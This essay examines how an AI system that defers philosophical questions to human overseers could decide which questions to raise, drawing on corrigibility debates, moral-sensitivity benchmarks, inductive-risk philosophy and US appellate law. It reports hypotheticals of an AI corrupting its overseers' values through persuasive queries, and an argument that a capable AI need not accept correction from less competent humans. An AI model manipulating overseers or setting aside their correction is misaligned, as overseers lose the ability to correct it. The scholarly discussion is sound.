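# Judging which philosophical questions inside a decision matter enough to defer

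## Why deferring philosophical questions requires a filter

Many practical decisions rest on philosophical assumptions. A hospital that ranks patients for a kidney transplant takes some view on how to weigh one person's life against another's, and a government that plans a nuclear waste store takes some view on what it owes to people thousands of years from now. An *embedded question* is a philosophical question whose answer people assume when they make a decision, whether or not they notice the question.

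When an AI system takes over a decision, it also takes over the philosophical questions embedded in it. Some researchers and developers would like such systems to *defer* at least the important questions, which means leaving them to a person or institution instead of acting on the system's own answers. But almost every decision contains embedded questions, and nobody has time to answer them all. A system that defers therefore needs a *significance filter*, a procedure for choosing which of the questions it has noticed are worth raising. Applying the filter requires judging how much a question matters, and it is far from clear that anyone can do that without partly answering the question.

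### A health budget with two possible uses

Suppose an AI system allocates a fixed health budget that can pay for only one of two programmes. The first sprays against mosquitoes and saves 100 infants, who each live 70 more years. The second provides heart care and saves 150 sixty-year-olds, who each live 20 more years. Nobody disputes these figures. The system answers to an official at the health ministry, whom it can consult before committing the money.

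With the facts fixed, at least four philosophical questions remain. The first is whether to count lives equally or to count years of life, since heart care saves more people but spraying gives each person it saves more years. The second is whether to discount future benefits, so that a year of life several decades from now counts for less than a year that begins tomorrow. This matters because most of the infants' extra years are far in the future. The third is whether death is a smaller loss to an infant than to an older person. Some philosophers think so because an infant has no plans and only a weak psychological connection to the adult it would become. The fourth is whether insects count morally. Spraying kills very large numbers of mosquitoes, so the decision requires an assumption either way.

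*Recognition* is noticing that a decision contains an embedded question, and *resolution* is reaching a justified answer to it. A careful reader of the budget could recognize all four questions in a few minutes. Resolving them is harder because each has more than one *live answer*, meaning an answer that nobody can reasonably rule out. Without resolving a question, the system can still assign each live answer a *credence*, which is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. It can also give the official a *conditional answer*, which states what follows for the decision if a given live answer is true. An example is "If insects count, the mosquitoes' deaths weigh against spraying," which someone with no view about insects can accept.

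### The argument from philosophical difficulty

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Wei Dai (2019), a computer engineer who has long written on AI safety, makes the general case for worrying about how AI systems handle philosophical questions. Dai starts from the premises that a good long-term future requires getting many of these questions right and that people find them hard. Dai then lists the ways AI could go well in this respect, assuming everything else about the AI goes well.

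Three of the ways match a list in Dai's earlier post *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"*. People could solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the solutions. They could instead solve *metaphilosophy*, which means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as they now understand mathematical reasoning, and program that in. Or they could have the AI learn philosophical reasoning from humans, or consult simulated humans, without the builders understanding how philosophical reasoning works.

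Other people proposed two more ways. In the first, the world halts technological progress after AI arrives but before space is colonized, and spends thousands or millions of years on reflection. In the second, AI systems are *corrigible* to their users, meaning they accept correction from them. Some of those users care about getting philosophy right, the systems keep these users safe and get them a fair share of resources, and the questions eventually get answered. The second way works only if enough users care and ignorance causes no disaster in the meantime.

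Dai concludes that something will probably go wrong on each of these routes. Competition pushes developers to move before they are ready, coordination is hard, and people's values and judgement can fail under the new conditions. So AI developers have a smaller target to hit than it would otherwise appear.

This argument works by enumeration, so it is only as good as its list. One commenter, Shmi, called it an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that the list recorded what people had managed to think of, and that finding only difficult approaches after searching for some time is evidence that the problem is difficult. That seems fair, though the evidence is modest. Shmi made a better point with an example from physics. A mathematical inconsistency in quantum electrodynamics led Soviet physicists to reject the whole approach for years. Other physicists found a way to calculate around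 it, and the theory became the most precise in physics even though the inconsistency remained. Perhaps AI developers can likewise make adequate progress while most philosophical difficulties stay open.

Another commenter, William_S, drew a related distinction between answering philosophical questions well enough for a pretty good future and answering them so well that the future is the best possible. Wei Dai agreed there was a significant chance that the first is not so hard, but thought it unwise to rely on luck when the risk is existential. The distinction matters a lot for deferral because, if a pretty good future depends on only a few of the questions, a system that could identify those few and pass them on would do most of what people need from it.

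### Asking the overseers

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to the post with a draft opinion for a newsletter. Shah was most optimistic that the corrigible route would "just work", meaning that developers solve alignment and enough of the overseers (the people who supervise the AI) care about these questions, so they get solved. Shah was also very uncertain, and thought the issue seemed to be more about humans than about AI. Joe Carlsmith expresses a similar hope for many cases in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*.

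Dai's first objection was that an AI system might corrupt the values of the people it answers to, either because somebody uses it for that purpose or by accident. Shah treated deliberate corruption as a problem of incentives, which policy might address. For accidental corruption, Shah argued that overseers who care about philosophy will watch for drift in their own values, and that a corrigible system will take care if they make this concern clear to it.

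Dai then asked who the overseers would be. Competition between providers tends to make AI systems serve whoever buys them, in which case ordinary users must also care about philosophy and be averse to risk. If the companies keep control instead, they hold tremendous power, which also corrupts. Shah agreed that company control would be a problem, but hoped that most power would rest with the overseers and that broader governance would stop users from seriously harming others.

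The remaining objection bears most directly on deferral. Wei Dai observed that in a fast-moving world, a corrigible AI might need to query its overseers about a great many things. The queries can also corrupt the people who receive them. In the health budget example, this could happen without any bad intent. An official who reads ten well-written pages on why an infant's death is a lesser loss may come away with a new view of infants, perhaps much more because of the skill of the writing than the merit of the argument.

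Shah answered that a query of this kind would also corrupt the person if the same thought came to them unaided, so the danger is not specific to AI. Shah suggested that the overseer and the system could develop a theory of value corruption together, and the system could hold back risky queries until the theory was complete. Dai preferred to solve metaphilosophy well enough for the AI to tell good arguments from merely persuasive ones, or to find a way to recover from corruption.

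Shah's proposal is sensible but incomplete, because to hold back risky queries while the theory is unfinished, the system must already be able to tell them from safe ones. Shah's reply also does not address the number of queries. A system that raised every philosophical question embedded in every decision would overwhelm its overseers, who would presumably soon approve whatever it sent them.

Developers already assume some selection of this kind. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent and goals, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". In one of its examples, a user wants a tidy desktop and the assistant deletes every file on it. It is fairly easy to see when a question is appropriate in that case, because deleting files is drastic and the user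 knows what they meant. The health official has no ready answer about insects or infants, and "as appropriate" gives little help in deciding which of the four questions to send.

### What the reply relies on

Consulting the overseers lets the system avoid philosophical difficulty only if it can tell when to consult them without first working out the answer. If it had to resolve the question about infants before it could see that there was one, it would already have done the work by the time the official answered. The corrigible route thus relies on the *recognition-resolution asymmetry*, the claim that recognizing a philosophical question is much easier than resolving it.

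The claim is very plausible in its plain form. First-year students learn to spot the assumption that a year of life is worth the same at any age, and their teachers still disagree about whether it is true. However, Dai's later interview in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, a podcast episode from the research organization Forethought, covers "illegible problems", crucially important issues that hardly anyone is aware of. Such problems suggest that recognition is not always easy, but they do not show that it is hard in ordinary cases. A system that noticed only the familiar questions would still notice far more than it could raise.

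A more serious doubt concerns what the system must do after it recognizes such a question. In *The limits of corrigibility* (2018), Stuart Armstrong argued that, outside a few simple examples, strong corrigibility requires working out what human values are. Paul Christiano, whose use of the concept Armstrong was criticizing, agreed in reply that nobody had yet defined it precisely. If Armstrong is right, a system cannot first become corrigible and then leave the hard questions about value to people, because becoming corrigible requires some of the answers.

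### The objection in steps

Armstrong's claim is about corrigibility as a whole. A narrower objection applies to deferral, and although it seems to have no standard statement, it is simple enough to set out:

1. Nearly every decision contains embedded questions, and a capable system can notice many of them at little cost. So recognition is cheap.
2. The people in charge cannot answer all of these questions, so the system cannot raise all of them. It needs a significance filter.
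3. A significance filter has to judge the stakes of each question, that is, how much worse the decision may turn out if it rests on a wrong answer.
4. To judge the stakes, the system must settle which answers are live, how likely each one is, and how much each would change the value of the outcomes. To settle these things is already to answer the question in part.
5. Therefore, a system that filters well must have partial answers to the very questions it defers, and the advantage of recognition over resolution shrinks or disappears.

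The mosquitoes illustrate premise 4. If insects do not count at all, the question about them is worth none of the official's time. If each mosquito's death has even a slight weight, the number of mosquitoes may make it the most important question in the budget. A system that drops the question as silly in effect acts as if insects do not count, and a system that raises it has judged the opposite answer likely enough to consider. Formal methods do not remove the problem. Decision theorists can calculate the *value of information*, which is how much better the expected result is if one learns the answer before choosing, but the calculation depends on credences. Where the plausible answers belong to different moral theories, it also depends on an *exchange rate between theories*, which is how much value on one theory equals a unit of value on another. Whether that rate can be set neutrally is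 itself a philosophical question.

The argument appears valid if one reads premise 4 strongly enough, and the whole dispute is about how strongly to read it. On a strong reading, a system can judge the stakes only if it already has something close to the correct answer. It could then act on that answer, and deferring would add little accuracy. On a weaker reading, the system needs only a list of plausible answers and a rough credence in each. That is still part of an answer, but it is much easier to get than the whole.

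Medical referral gives some support to the weaker reading. A family doctor needs to know enough cardiology to suspect heart disease, but not enough to operate, and referral works despite this partial knowledge. Family doctors, though, eventually find out whether the patients they sent home were ill, and they adjust. If a system never asks about insects, nobody will tell it that it should have, so its errors of omission may persist for as long as it runs. The comparison therefore supports the idea that partial answers can be enough, but gives much less reason to think that a system would get them right.

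### Two grounds for deferral

How much the objection weakens the case for deferral also depends on why one wants a system to defer. There are two quite different reasons, and people often confuse them.

The first reason to defer is that the person may know better. Anthropic uses a version of this reason in the constitution for its Claude models. It wants Claude to prioritize safety over its own ethics because it worries that its "efforts to give Claude good enough ethical values will fail", in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. The people who check a model with bad values don't need to be especially good at philosophy if they can catch errors that the model cannot see in itself. Anthropic does not expect Claude to stop at every philosophical question inside a decision. It hopes that Claude, like human agents, can be ethical in practice without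 first resolving difficult theoretical questions, which leaves most of them to the model's own judgement.

This first ground weakens as AI systems improve. In a later post, *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence*, Dai argues that because humans are not very competent at philosophy, a corrigible AI would often have to accept "correction" from people who are wrong about very important matters. This is hard to justify if the AI is more competent than they are. Matthew Adelstein, who blogs on ethics, goes further in an interview for Forethought, arguing that handing high-stakes decisions to AI is the most likely route to a great future, provided that people build AI systems they can trust to do reflective moral philosophy. His argument depends heavily on that condition. According to the same interview, people may be unable to tell whether an AI has become better than they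 are at philosophy, because they would have to evaluate work beyond their own competence. Until somebody solves that problem, the first ground keeps some force even when the AI is very capable.

The second reason is that the decision belongs to the person. A patient may refuse an operation even though the surgeon knows more about it. Similarly, the health official acts for a public whose money is at stake and who can hold the official to account. This reason does not weaken as the system becomes more competent. It can change only if the authority to decide moves, as it would if voters elected AI representatives, one of the arrangements Adelstein discusses.

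The two grounds for deferring call for different filters. If the system asks for the sake of accuracy, it should raise the question about infants only when the official is likely to answer it better than the system would, and a partial answer inside the filter does harm only when it is mistaken. If the system asks because the official has a right to decide, it should raise the question even when it could answer it better itself. In that case, a filter that drops the question without telling the official takes away part of the official's decision, even if the filter's partial answer is correct.

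## Listing the questions a decision contains

Before a system can filter the philosophical questions in a decision, it needs a list of them. One way to make the list is to write down what the decision assumes and keep the assumptions that some serious position denies. The first premise of the objection to deferral is that making such a list takes little work. That is probably true for familiar questions in a tidy description of a decision, but much less certain elsewhere.

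### Denying assumptions one at a time

Suppose the system leans towards heart care because it saves more people. That reason supports the choice only if saving more people is better even when each of them gains fewer years. It also assumes that the ministry may compare totals across groups of people at all, which some philosophers deny, arguing that no single person suffers the total. The system writes down premises like these until the conclusion follows from them, then looks for anyone who would deny each one.

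If the system denies that heart patients live 20 more years on average, it raises a factual question, which doctors can settle from their records. If it denies that preventing a death is good at all, hardly anyone agrees, so it can drop the question. Some philosophers do deny that an infant loses at least as much by dying as an older person does, so this assumption goes on the list. How serious a position must be to count is a matter of judgement. A generous standard does little harm at this stage, because the system can remove a question later but cannot consider one it never listed.

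The system should go through the same steps for the option it is inclined to reject. The argument for spraying needs a premise about insects, but the argument for heart care does not, because the mosquitoes' deaths, if they are bad, count only in favour of heart care. A system that preferred heart care and examined only the argument for it would therefore miss the question about insects.

Assumptions are harder to list when they are built into the tools people use to decide. The ministry's software may discount future years of life at a fixed rate that somebody chose decades ago. Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, describes students who apply a statistical threshold as their teachers showed them, and laboratory technicians who use devices without understanding the trade-offs behind them. He borrows Per Wikman-Svahn's term *value inertia* for the way old value judgements persist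 in a practice after people have forgotten making them.

Medical statistics can also contain hidden assumptions. Hicks's review of *Exploring Inductive Risk*, a collection of essays on values in science, describes a chapter by Stanev about clinical trials with a composite outcome, such as "death or non-fatal heart attack or re-hospitalization". A treatment might prevent many non-fatal heart attacks, cause a few extra deaths, and still lower the combined count. Whether it is a success depends on how bad a death is compared with a heart attack that the patient survives. A system that reads only the combined count will miss the assumption behind it. To find such assumptions, the system must check how every figure it relies on is defined.

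### Why the list has no natural end

Even with every tool open to inspection, the system could not finish the list, because one question can usually be split into several. One example is the assumption that the mosquitoes' deaths do not count against spraying. Someone who rejects it probably holds that mosquitoes can feel something, that any creature that feels counts morally whatever its species, that death harms a creature with no plans for the future, and that a very large number of tiny harms can add up to a large one. Philosophers dispute each of these claims separately. A typical mosquito's life might also contain more suffering than pleasure, in which case killing it might be a benefit and so count in favour of spraying.

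Each part can be divided further. Answering whether mosquitoes feel anything depends partly on what sort of evidence could show it and on whether feeling comes in degrees. The budget doesn't determine where to stop dividing. If an assumption holds only when several narrower claims all hold, the system can describe the same decision by listing either one broad question or several narrow ones.

The number of questions on a list means very little because it depends on how somebody wrote them. If a developer reports that a system found nine of the ten questions in a decision, that score mostly reflects how the ten were written. Wording can also affect what the filter does later. If the system scores each question separately and drops those below some level of importance, it may lose a question that would have passed as a whole but was divided into parts that each look minor. To avoid this, the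 system needs to group related questions and judge them together before it discards any.

The list can also grow because deciding how much to worry about an assumption involves further assumptions. Magnus describes this regress for ordinary beliefs. A philosopher glances at a lamp and sees that it is on. If he had to weigh the consequences of being wrong before believing it, he would need beliefs about those consequences, then would have to weigh the consequences of being wrong about those beliefs, and so on without end. Pursuing this as far as possible would be "more like a neurosis than like epistemic responsibility". Magnus concludes that a sensible weighing of consequences is a standard for judging a belief, and that people need not do the weighing every time they form one. Similarly, a complete list of embedded questions can be a standard for criticizing a system that missed a question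 that mattered, but no system can complete the list before it decides.

### How well models find what matters

The closest experimental evidence on whether recognizing these questions takes little effort comes from research on *moral sensitivity*, the ability to pick out the morally relevant features of a situation. A feature differs slightly from an embedded question. In the health budget, one feature is that some of the patients are infants, and the question is whether their deaths are a lesser loss. But a system that overlooks the feature is unlikely to find the question.

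*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) criticizes most tests of moral reasoning for identifying the moral questions for the model. Test writers leave out irrelevant details, choose loaded verbs such as "steal" and "lie", and finish with an explicit dilemma. In one scenario from an earlier dataset, a doctor with enough medicine for one patient must choose between an elderly person and a young child "who has a longer life ahead". The quoted phrase points the model to the question about years of life, whereas in the health budget the system would have to find that question in a table of figures.

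The researchers ran two experiments to see how much this help matters. In the first, they gave six language models 12 short scenarios from published datasets. They asked each model for up to five morally relevant features, weights for those features adding up to 100, a reason for each feature, a conclusion about what to do, and any further information that would help. They put the same questions to 22 people without philosophical training and kept the best human response to each scenario. Then 590 other people compared pairs of responses and chose which one did each task better, without using an answer key.

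The researchers wrote 12 new scenarios for the second experiment, starting from an unpublished collection of stories. They removed morally loaded language and surrounded the relevant features with irrelevant details such as the weather, the colour of the walls and people's clothes. They also added responses from professional philosophers. In this experiment, 586 people did the judging.

The researchers used the pairwise choices to estimate how each model compared with the untrained people. In the table, a positive number means judges preferred the model's responses, and a negative number means they preferred the human ones. A dash marks a difference that was not statistically significant.

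| | Identifying features, published scenarios | Identifying features, new scenarios | Weighting features, published scenarios | Weighting features, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | – | 0.28 | – |
| o1 | 0.24 | – | 0.25 | – |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 | −0.14 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | −0.35 | 0.18 | −0.34 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | – | −0.21 | – | −0.17 |
| Llama 3.3 | – | – | – | – |

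The numbers are log-odds, which convert into probabilities. GPT-4o's 0.33 means its list of features would beat the human list about 58 times in 100, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's −0.35 means its list would win only about 41 times in 100. These differences are modest, but their direction changed between the published scenarios and the new ones. Four models identified features better than people did in the published scenarios, while in the new ones none did better and three did worse. Weighting followed a similar pattern, with three models better than people in the published scenarios and two worse in the new ones. In the new scenarios, no model differed significantly from people at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion.

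Kilov and colleagues conclude from the reversal that existing tests overestimate models' moral reasoning. This is reasonable, but the experiments do not isolate the cause. Unlike the new scenarios, the published ones may have been in the models' training data. The new scenarios also had more clutter and more neutral wording. Any of these differences could explain part of the drop.

The limit of five features matters more for deferral. A model that found fifteen features had to leave out ten, and judges saw only the five it chose. The task therefore tested both finding features and choosing among them, so the poor results may come from models that found many features but chose badly. That would be a problem for a significance filter, which has to choose the questions that matter.

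The judges are another source of doubt. They had no special training, and they rated the philosophers no higher than ordinary people on any of the tasks. Philosophers may be no better at finding what matters in everyday dilemmas, or untrained judges may not recognize a better list when they see one. The experiments cannot show which explanation is right, so the weighting scores are especially hard to treat as evidence of correct weighting.

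### Stable lists and correct lists

The models in those experiments are now old, and a later study by much of the same group found more favourable results with newer ones. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026) built MORPH-1K, a set of 1,000 scenarios, and tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers added material that should make no moral difference and checked whether the models' answers stayed the same, instead of asking people to judge the answers.

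The researchers gave each model a scenario and asked for all the morally relevant features, without limiting the list to five. They then repeated the request under five conditions, adding a positive, neutral or negative unrelated story before the scenario, irrelevant details inside it, or an unrelated chat history before it. To compare two lists, they used software that represents the meaning of each as a vector (a long row of numbers) and calculates how closely the vectors point in the same direction, with a score of 1 meaning the same direction. The baseline was the similarity between a model's answers to unrelated scenarios, which averaged 0.61 across the models.

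The average similarity between the clean and cluttered versions ranged from 0.80 to 0.86, and every large model stayed well above its baseline in every condition. A much smaller model, which the researchers included to check the measure, fell to its baseline or below in several conditions. So the measure can detect a failure, and the large models did not fail in this way. The number of features was much less stable, changing significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and condition.

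Kilov and colleagues interpret the changing number of items as a change of format, in which a model divides much the same content more or less finely. We would expect this if the list has no natural unit. But they acknowledge that the changes might also reflect moral differences that the similarity score is too coarse to detect.

This second possibility matters for deferral because the score averages the similarities of all the features in a list. Suppose a model lists ten features in the clean version, and nine reappear word for word in the cluttered version. The tenth is missing, and the closest remaining feature has a similarity to it of only 0.6. The average for the clean list is then 0.96, higher than any model achieved in the study. This is acceptable for a study of overall robustness, but the missing feature could be the only one that mattered to a system that must notice the one question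 a budget depends on.

The scenarios were also easier than those in the group's second experiment of 2025. GPT-5.4 wrote them, with instructions to include a clear moral tension, and the researchers chose the clearest examples. In one, a woman wants to replace her family's traditional way of sharing care for older relatives with a paid agency. The scenario ends by stating that she must decide whether respecting established family structures is "an obligation in itself", which is nearly a finished philosophical question. When the researchers added clutter, they left the original wording in place, so the models had to keep track of a question already in the text rather than discover one.

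A stable list can also be a bad one. The researchers point out that a model that gave the same generic list every time would appear perfectly stable while being sensitive to nothing. The measure also doesn't show whether a model ranks the features well, which a filter needs even more. It ignores their order, so a model that always put the insects last would get the same score as one that always put them first. The 2025 experiments did examine weighting, but only through the preferences of untrained judges.

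A test of ranking probably cannot avoid this problem entirely, because marking a ranking as wrong requires an independent view of what matters most, and in philosophical questions that view is itself in dispute. Using another language model as the judge would not solve this, since someone would first have to establish that the judge can rank. A tester could still look for inconsistency. For example, if a budget were changed to kill ten times as many mosquitoes, the question about insects should not become less important. These checks would catch careless rankings, but a model with a consistent and mistaken view of insects would pass them all.

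### What one must know to notice a question

The difficulty goes back to an older problem in moral philosophy. Immanuel Kant proposed that people test a plan by asking whether they could will everyone to act on the same principle. The result depends on how they describe the plan, and the test doesn't determine which description to use. For example, someone who borrows money without intending to repay it could describe this as raising some cash, and nothing seems wrong with everyone doing that. If he describes it as making a false promise, the plan fails the test.

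The Kantian philosopher Barbara Herman gave a well-known answer in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1985), which argues that people must already have some moral knowledge before they apply any test. She calls this knowledge *rules of moral salience*. People acquire these rules as they grow up, and the rules shape which features of a situation they notice as needing moral attention. Someone with a normal upbringing sees the deception in a transaction directly, rather than inferring it after first seeing the transaction as neutral.

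If Herman is right, recognition always has moral content. An agent with no moral views could not make the list, because it could not tell that a false promise is worth mentioning and a grey jacket is not. This supports the objection's claim that a filter needs part of an answer, and extends it to the earlier step of making the list.

However, a person who has learned Herman's rules of salience knows that deception needs a justification, but must still judge whether a particular lie is justified. Similarly, a system can know that killing a sentient creature requires some reason without knowing how much a mosquito's death matters or whether mosquitoes are sentient. Recognizing a moral question therefore still takes less knowledge than resolving it, although the difference is smaller than it would be if recognition required no moral knowledge.

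A greater worry is that people's rules of salience can be wrong in ways they find hard to see. Those who grow up thinking of insects only as pests will describe spraying as pest control, a description that doesn't raise the question of whether the insects matter. A language model learns much of what it treats as salient from human writing, so it will presumably notice the questions people have written about and share many of their blind spots.

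One scenario from the 2025 experiments shows how a blind spot might be corrected. Julian's grandmother serves him grilled octopus at her eightieth birthday dinner, a week after he finished a book about the intelligence and emotions of octopuses. The moral question about the meal is fairly easy to find because the scenario mentions the book. Without that detail, many readers would see at most a family dinner and an awkward choice of restaurant. Experience and argument can change what stands out, as the book did for Julian. But a system that lists questions for an official can list only what stands out to it at the time, so it will miss questions that only a future book would make visible.

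### Handing over the whole list

If selecting questions requires so much judgement, the system might try to avoid it by sending the official every question it found, with its credence in each live answer and the decision that would follow from that answer. Philosophers of science have debated a similar proposal about expert advice for about seventy years.

The debate began with Richard Rudner's article *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Magnus illustrates this with a study of whether a chemical causes cancer. With a looser statistical threshold, the scientists will conclude that more harmless chemicals cause cancer, while with a stricter one they will clear more dangerous chemicals.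 They cannot learn from the data which error is worse, so their choice of threshold involves a value judgement. Philosophers now call this the *argument from inductive risk*.

Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable each hypothesis is and leave the decision to people who will apply their own values. Later writers proposed versions without exact probabilities. Gregor Betz, as Hicks quotes him, wants scientists to offer "hedged hypotheses that make the uncertainties explicit". A system that passes on credences and conditional answers would follow much the same advice.

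Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 80 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 80 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for this was good enough. Heather Douglas extends the point in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, arguing that scientists need value judgements even in the internal stages of their reasoning and that attempts to avoid this fail. Henschen, however, argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* (2021) that Douglas and others have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who held that deciding how to act presupposes value judgements but deciding what to believe does not.

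Levi's distinction gives little help to a system that spends a health budget, because the system has to act. Jeffrey's proposal looks more useful, but it depends on scientists supplying the facts and officials supplying the values. Embedded questions do not divide in this way. A chemist can give a probability that a substance causes cancer without judging how bad cancer is, but a system that gives a 5 percent credence to the claim that insects count morally has already made a judgement about value. The official cannot simply add her own values to this number, because the number is about those values.

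Conditional answers avoid that problem, because the official can accept them without having a view about insects. But a list of them without credences doesn't help her decide which ones deserve her time.

### Too many choices to defer

In their 2017 chapter *Inductive Risk, Deferred Decisions, and Climate Science Advising*, Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown examined the proposal in a setting where advisers have tried to follow it. They discuss two models of how scientists should advise governments on climate change, both of which leave the value judgements and the choice between options to policymakers. Roger Pielke's "honest broker" sets out the available options. Under the "pragmatic-enlightened model" of Ottmar Edenhofer and Martin Kowarsch, scientists map out possible policy pathways and their consequences.

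As Hicks summarizes their argument, Havstad and Brown reply that this is impossible because of what they call *choice amplification*. There are so many possible pathways that nobody can navigate them without making value-laden decisions. An adviser who reduces them to a manageable number has already made some of the policymakers' choices.

If each of the health budget's four questions has two live answers, there are 16 combinations. Ten such questions give 1,024, and twenty give more than a million. The questions also depend on each other. If the official decides to count lives equally and ignore how long they last, it no longer matters whether future years should count for less. An adviser who asks about discounting first may therefore spend an hour of the official's time on a question that her next answer makes irrelevant.

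This argument is strong against a printed report, whose authors must choose the pathways before anyone reads it, but weaker against an AI system that can recalculate while the official waits. She can answer twenty questions one at a time instead of looking through a million combinations, and she can often skip some questions because earlier answers make them irrelevant. The health budget is also an easier case than climate policy, because every combination leads to one of two programmes, whereas climate policy has a vast range of possible outcomes.

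The rest of Havstad and Brown's case is still serious. The system must decide how finely to divide the questions, what order to ask them in, and how to word them. According to Hicks, Powers argues in another chapter of the same collection that even a choice of scientific terms can carry the risks that Rudner identified. An official may well respond differently to "Do the deaths of insects matter?" and "Should children die to spare mosquitoes?", although both concern the same assumption. If she also had to approve the division, order and wording of every question, she would have a new list of decisions to make before she could start on the original one.

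Frank, in *Making Uncertainties Explicit* (2017), takes a middle position on Jeffrey's proposal, arguing that scientists can follow it where their choice of methods adds little further uncertainty, and where neither they nor the decision-makers are likely to manipulate or misunderstand the reported uncertainties. He argues that climate science does not meet these conditions. A small, well-defined decision might meet them. For example, an official who has time, understands four plainly worded questions and trusts the system could probably receive all four. The conditions become harder to meet as the list grows, partly because people who receive too many questions stop reading them carefully.

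Another response is to change who makes the list. *Climate science advice and values* (2024), a philosophy thesis on the pragmatic-enlightened model, agrees that deferring to policymakers fails, because the choices are too complex and each one involves values. It suggests drawing on research into public participation to repair some of these problems. In the health budget, parents from malarial areas and heart patients could help to write the questions before the official sees them. They would probably notice things that the system and the ministry had missed. But mosquitoes, which the decision also affects, could not take part, and the people who did would add to the list, which somebody would still have to shorten.

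Even an adviser who could hand over every question may not be right to do so. Frisch (2020), in *Uncertainties, Values, and Climate Targets*, argues that scientists who only hedge can violate a "no-passing-the-buck" principle, which requires them in some circumstances to give their own scientific judgement. An official could reasonably make the same complaint about a system that had good grounds for an opinion but sent her twenty conditional statements instead. The complaint is strongest when the purpose of deferral is accuracy, and hedging is easier to defend when the purpose is to respect the official's right to decide. Ward and Creel (2024), in *To Hedge or Not to Hedge*, reject Betz's claim that hedging can keep science free of values, but think he is right to look for political principles that would recommend hedging in public. They base their version of the idea on *public justification*,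 which roughly requires people with public authority to offer reasons that the public can accept.

Havstad and Brown give good reasons to think that an adviser cannot defer every value judgement in a complex decision, but an adviser may still be able to defer the most important ones. In an online exchange with Brown, Havstad worried that if inductive risk is present in almost every judgement, pointing it out does not help anyone find the cases that need discussion. She wanted to identify the "extremely risky decisions" that people were making without proper attention to values.

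Magnus took up her question in *The scope and force of epistemic risk* (2016). He answered that the important cases are those in which the values at issue are significant, and admitted that this was not very informative. He then listed some ways values can be significant. People may disagree about costs and benefits in a way that leads them to different conclusions, or they may disagree about whether a matter is vital or trivial. An observer can often detect such disagreements without taking a side. But he also included cases in which people would disagree if they made the value judgements they ought to make, and identifying those cases requires some view about what people ought to value.

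Magnus added that when everyone agrees the costs and benefits are small, their agreement "is itself a value judgement". He was writing about scientific beliefs, but the remark is similar to the fourth premise of the objection to deferral, that judging a question's stakes already partly answers it.

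## Judging that a question is open without deciding it

A filter can safely drop a question that has a settled answer, such as whether preventing a death is good at all. A question is *open* if it has at least two live answers, so the system has to judge whether each question has one answer that is clearly better supported than the rest. It could weigh the arguments, but doing that carefully would already be starting to resolve the question. It could instead ask whether competent judges disagree about the question, or could disagree. If this works, the system can leave weighing the arguments to others.

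Lawyers in the United States and the European Union have used versions of the indirect way for decades. Judges there must pick out the questions that deserve another court's attention, and they are supposed to do so without deciding those questions. People have long disputed whether judges can do this.

### Whether reasonable judges could disagree

In the United States, a prisoner who unsuccessfully challenges a conviction or sentence in a federal district court cannot appeal without a *certificate of appealability*. A judge may grant one only if the prisoner makes "a substantial showing of the denial of a constitutional ...". Judges apply this standard by asking whether reasonable jurists could disagree with the district court's decision or think that the issue deserves to go further. The prisoner does not have to show that the appeal would succeed.

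In *Buck v. Davis* (2017), which FindLaw reproduces, the Supreme Court found that the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeal court whose region includes Texas, had overlooked this difference. A Texas jury had convicted Duane Buck of murder, and it could sentence him to death only if it found him likely to be violent in future. Buck's own lawyer called a psychologist who thought future violence unlikely but also testified that Buck was statistically more likely to be violent because he is black. The jury sentenced him to death. Buck later argued that his lawyer's conduct had violated his right to effective counsel. Another lawyer had failed to raise this claim at the proper time, so Buck had to show "extraordinary circumstances" to reopen the case. The district court refused to reopen it, and the Fifth Circuit refused him the certificate he needed to appeal.

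The Fifth Circuit judges used the wording of the correct test, writing that jurists of reason would not debate the outcome. But they reached this conclusion by finding that Buck's circumstances were not extraordinary, which was the question the appeal would have decided. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for six justices, held that deciding the merits first reversed the proper order and placed too heavy a burden on the prisoner. He relied on an earlier ruling that a claim can be debatable even if every reasonable jurist would reject it after full consideration.

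Texas defended the Fifth Circuit as thorough. In one case, its judges had received nearly 200 pages of initial briefing and heard oral argument before they refused a certificate. Roberts thought this hurt the state's case, and he was surely right that a question needing so much work is unlikely to have had an obvious answer. The inference can fail, since a mathematician may spend weeks checking a proof and then have no doubt about it. But a filter that takes this much effort has lost most of its purpose, because the judges could have spent the same effort on the appeal.

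### What it takes to call a question closed

Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Alito, dissented. He accepted that a court can grant a certificate for a claim it may later reject, but argued that it cannot call a claim undebatable without first deciding that it is meritless. Roberts agreed that an undebatable claim must fail, but replied that a claim can also fail when it is debatable.

These two positions are closer than they look. A judge can grant a certificate without a view about who should win, but refusing one commits her to the view that the prisoner should lose, however she arrived at it. Similarly, in the mosquito case, a system can call the question about insects open without having an opinion on it, but it cannot call the question closed without accepting one of the answers. The fourth premise of the objection to deferral is that judging the stakes already partly answers the question.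 The close counterpart here, that judging whether a question is open already partly answers it, holds only for the questions that the system drops.

Thomas goes too far with the word "first". A judge may learn that a claim is hopeless from a binding precedent, or from the fact that every court to consider it has rejected it, just as most people know that the Earth is billions of years old without having dated any rocks. She has then accepted an answer without working it out herself. This takes little effort, which helps the case for deferral, but the answer is only as reliable as its source.

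### One test and very different refusal rates

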